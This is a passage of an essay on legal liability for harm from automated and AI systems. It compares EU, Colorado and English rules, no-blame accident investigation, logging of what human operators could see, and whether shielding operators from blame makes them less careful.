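The EU directive prevents a manufacturer from paying less because an operator also made a mistake. If a defective product and a third party's act both contributed to an injury, the manufacturer owes the victim full compensation and can then try to recover a share from the third party. An older directive had the same rule, but the new one explicitly defines software as a product. It also makes defects easier to prove, because courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect in some difficult cases.

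In *Benavides*, Tesla owed only its 33 percent share of the compensatory damages. Under the European rule, a manufacturer found to have sold a defective car would owe injured bystanders full compensation. A driver who sued over his own injuries might still get less, because courts may reduce the award for the injured person's own fault. The victim must also establish a defect. If the court finds only that the driver was careless, the manufacturer owes nothing, so the driver can still become a moral crumple zone.

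Nguyen and colleagues describe a Colorado rule for lawsuits brought under the state's antidiscrimination law over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. The rule divides fault between the system's developer and its deployer according to how much each was at fault. A loan officer who had to deliver the system's decision is neither, so the rule should keep the focus on the two companies. But it covers only discrimination claims and would not help the man with the false insurance letter.

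English law gives victims an unintended reason to blame the operator. An employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. There is no equivalent for software, because this kind of liability requires another person to have committed the wrong, and an AI system is not a legal person (Mandagere, 2026, *You could be liable for not using AI*). The man with the insurance letter could try to prove that the managers were negligent in allowing eight seconds, but it might be easier to prove that the employee approved a false statement. The insurer would then have to pay, as it should, but the judgment would blame the employee for the managers' carelessness.

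SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, whose legal statement Mandagere was explaining, concluded in July 2026 that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime. That may be right about compensation, but it leaves open whether courts will correctly identify the cause of the harm when they award it.

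### Investigation without blame

International rules direct aviation accident investigators to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame. The NTSB and the French BEA both follow this principle. Because they don't have to pick a culprit, they can ask why a trained person made a mistake. The BEA's findings about the missing speed message and the perverse stall warning came from such an inquiry.

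No-blame investigations have limits. The NTSB still put Vasquez's inattention first in its statement of probable cause, and readers can mistake a list of causes for a list of people to blame. Prosecutors also carry out their own inquiries. Victims have a right to know who was responsible, and an investigation designed not to assign blame can't replace a trial.

AI has no general equivalent. After a serious incident under the EU Act, the provider investigates its own system and must cooperate with the authorities. It must tell them before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects the evidence, but the first account of what went wrong still comes from a company with an interest in the answer. The British law on self-driving cars goes further and provides for independent inspectors, whose purpose is to reduce risk, not to establish blame or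 liability.

### Recording what the operator could see

An investigator can't judge an operator fairly without knowing what was on her screen. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For systems that identify people remotely, the logs must include the times of each use, the data behind a match, and the names of the people who verified it. The list doesn't include what else those people could see, what warnings they got, or how many other matches were waiting.

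A log of the operator's view would record what the screen displayed and for how long, which information she would have had to open separately, what she could do about a problem, and who had set the pace. For the false insurance letter, it would show that the letter was on her screen for eight seconds, that the policy was not displayed, and that her managers had set the target. Investigators could also replay the log to other trained people and count how many caught the mistake.

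Logs can also count against operators, as the camera footage and phone records did against Vasquez. Constant recording is intrusive, and an employer could use it to discipline staff for slow work. These are reasons to restrict who can open the logs and to make sure they record the company's choices as fully as the operator's. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short, since negligence claims can take years.

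### Would protected operators take less care?

The main objection to relieving operators of blame is that they may become careless. Studies reported by RAND and BCG suggest that people tend to work harder when they have to answer for the result. A driver who knows that nobody will prosecute him, for example, may be slower to put down his phone.

This is a good argument against general immunity, but few reformers want that. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA and usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator if the violation was unintentional. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for other operators would protect a dispatcher who trusted a wrong ranking, but not someone who watched television at the wheel.

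Threatening an operator with blame can also improve her work only as far as she is able to improve it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the insurer's system writes 1,000 false letters a year. An employee who has eight seconds to check each letter catches 30 of the false ones if she is relaxed and 50 if she is frightened. She would catch 600 if her managers gave her two minutes per letter and showed the policy on her screen. Persuading them to make those changes would therefore stop at least 550 more false letters, compared with 20 more from threatening her. If the insurer can satisfy a court or regulator by dismissing her, it has little reason to pay for the larger improvement.

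The objection is strongest for partly automated cars. A driver's attention can prevent many crashes, and no manager supervises him. A law that excused him whenever the system failed would probably lead to more deaths. The British Act avoids this by granting immunity only when the car does not need watching. The immunity has not yet taken effect, so there are no crash records to show whether protected drivers respond more slowly when the car signals them to take over.
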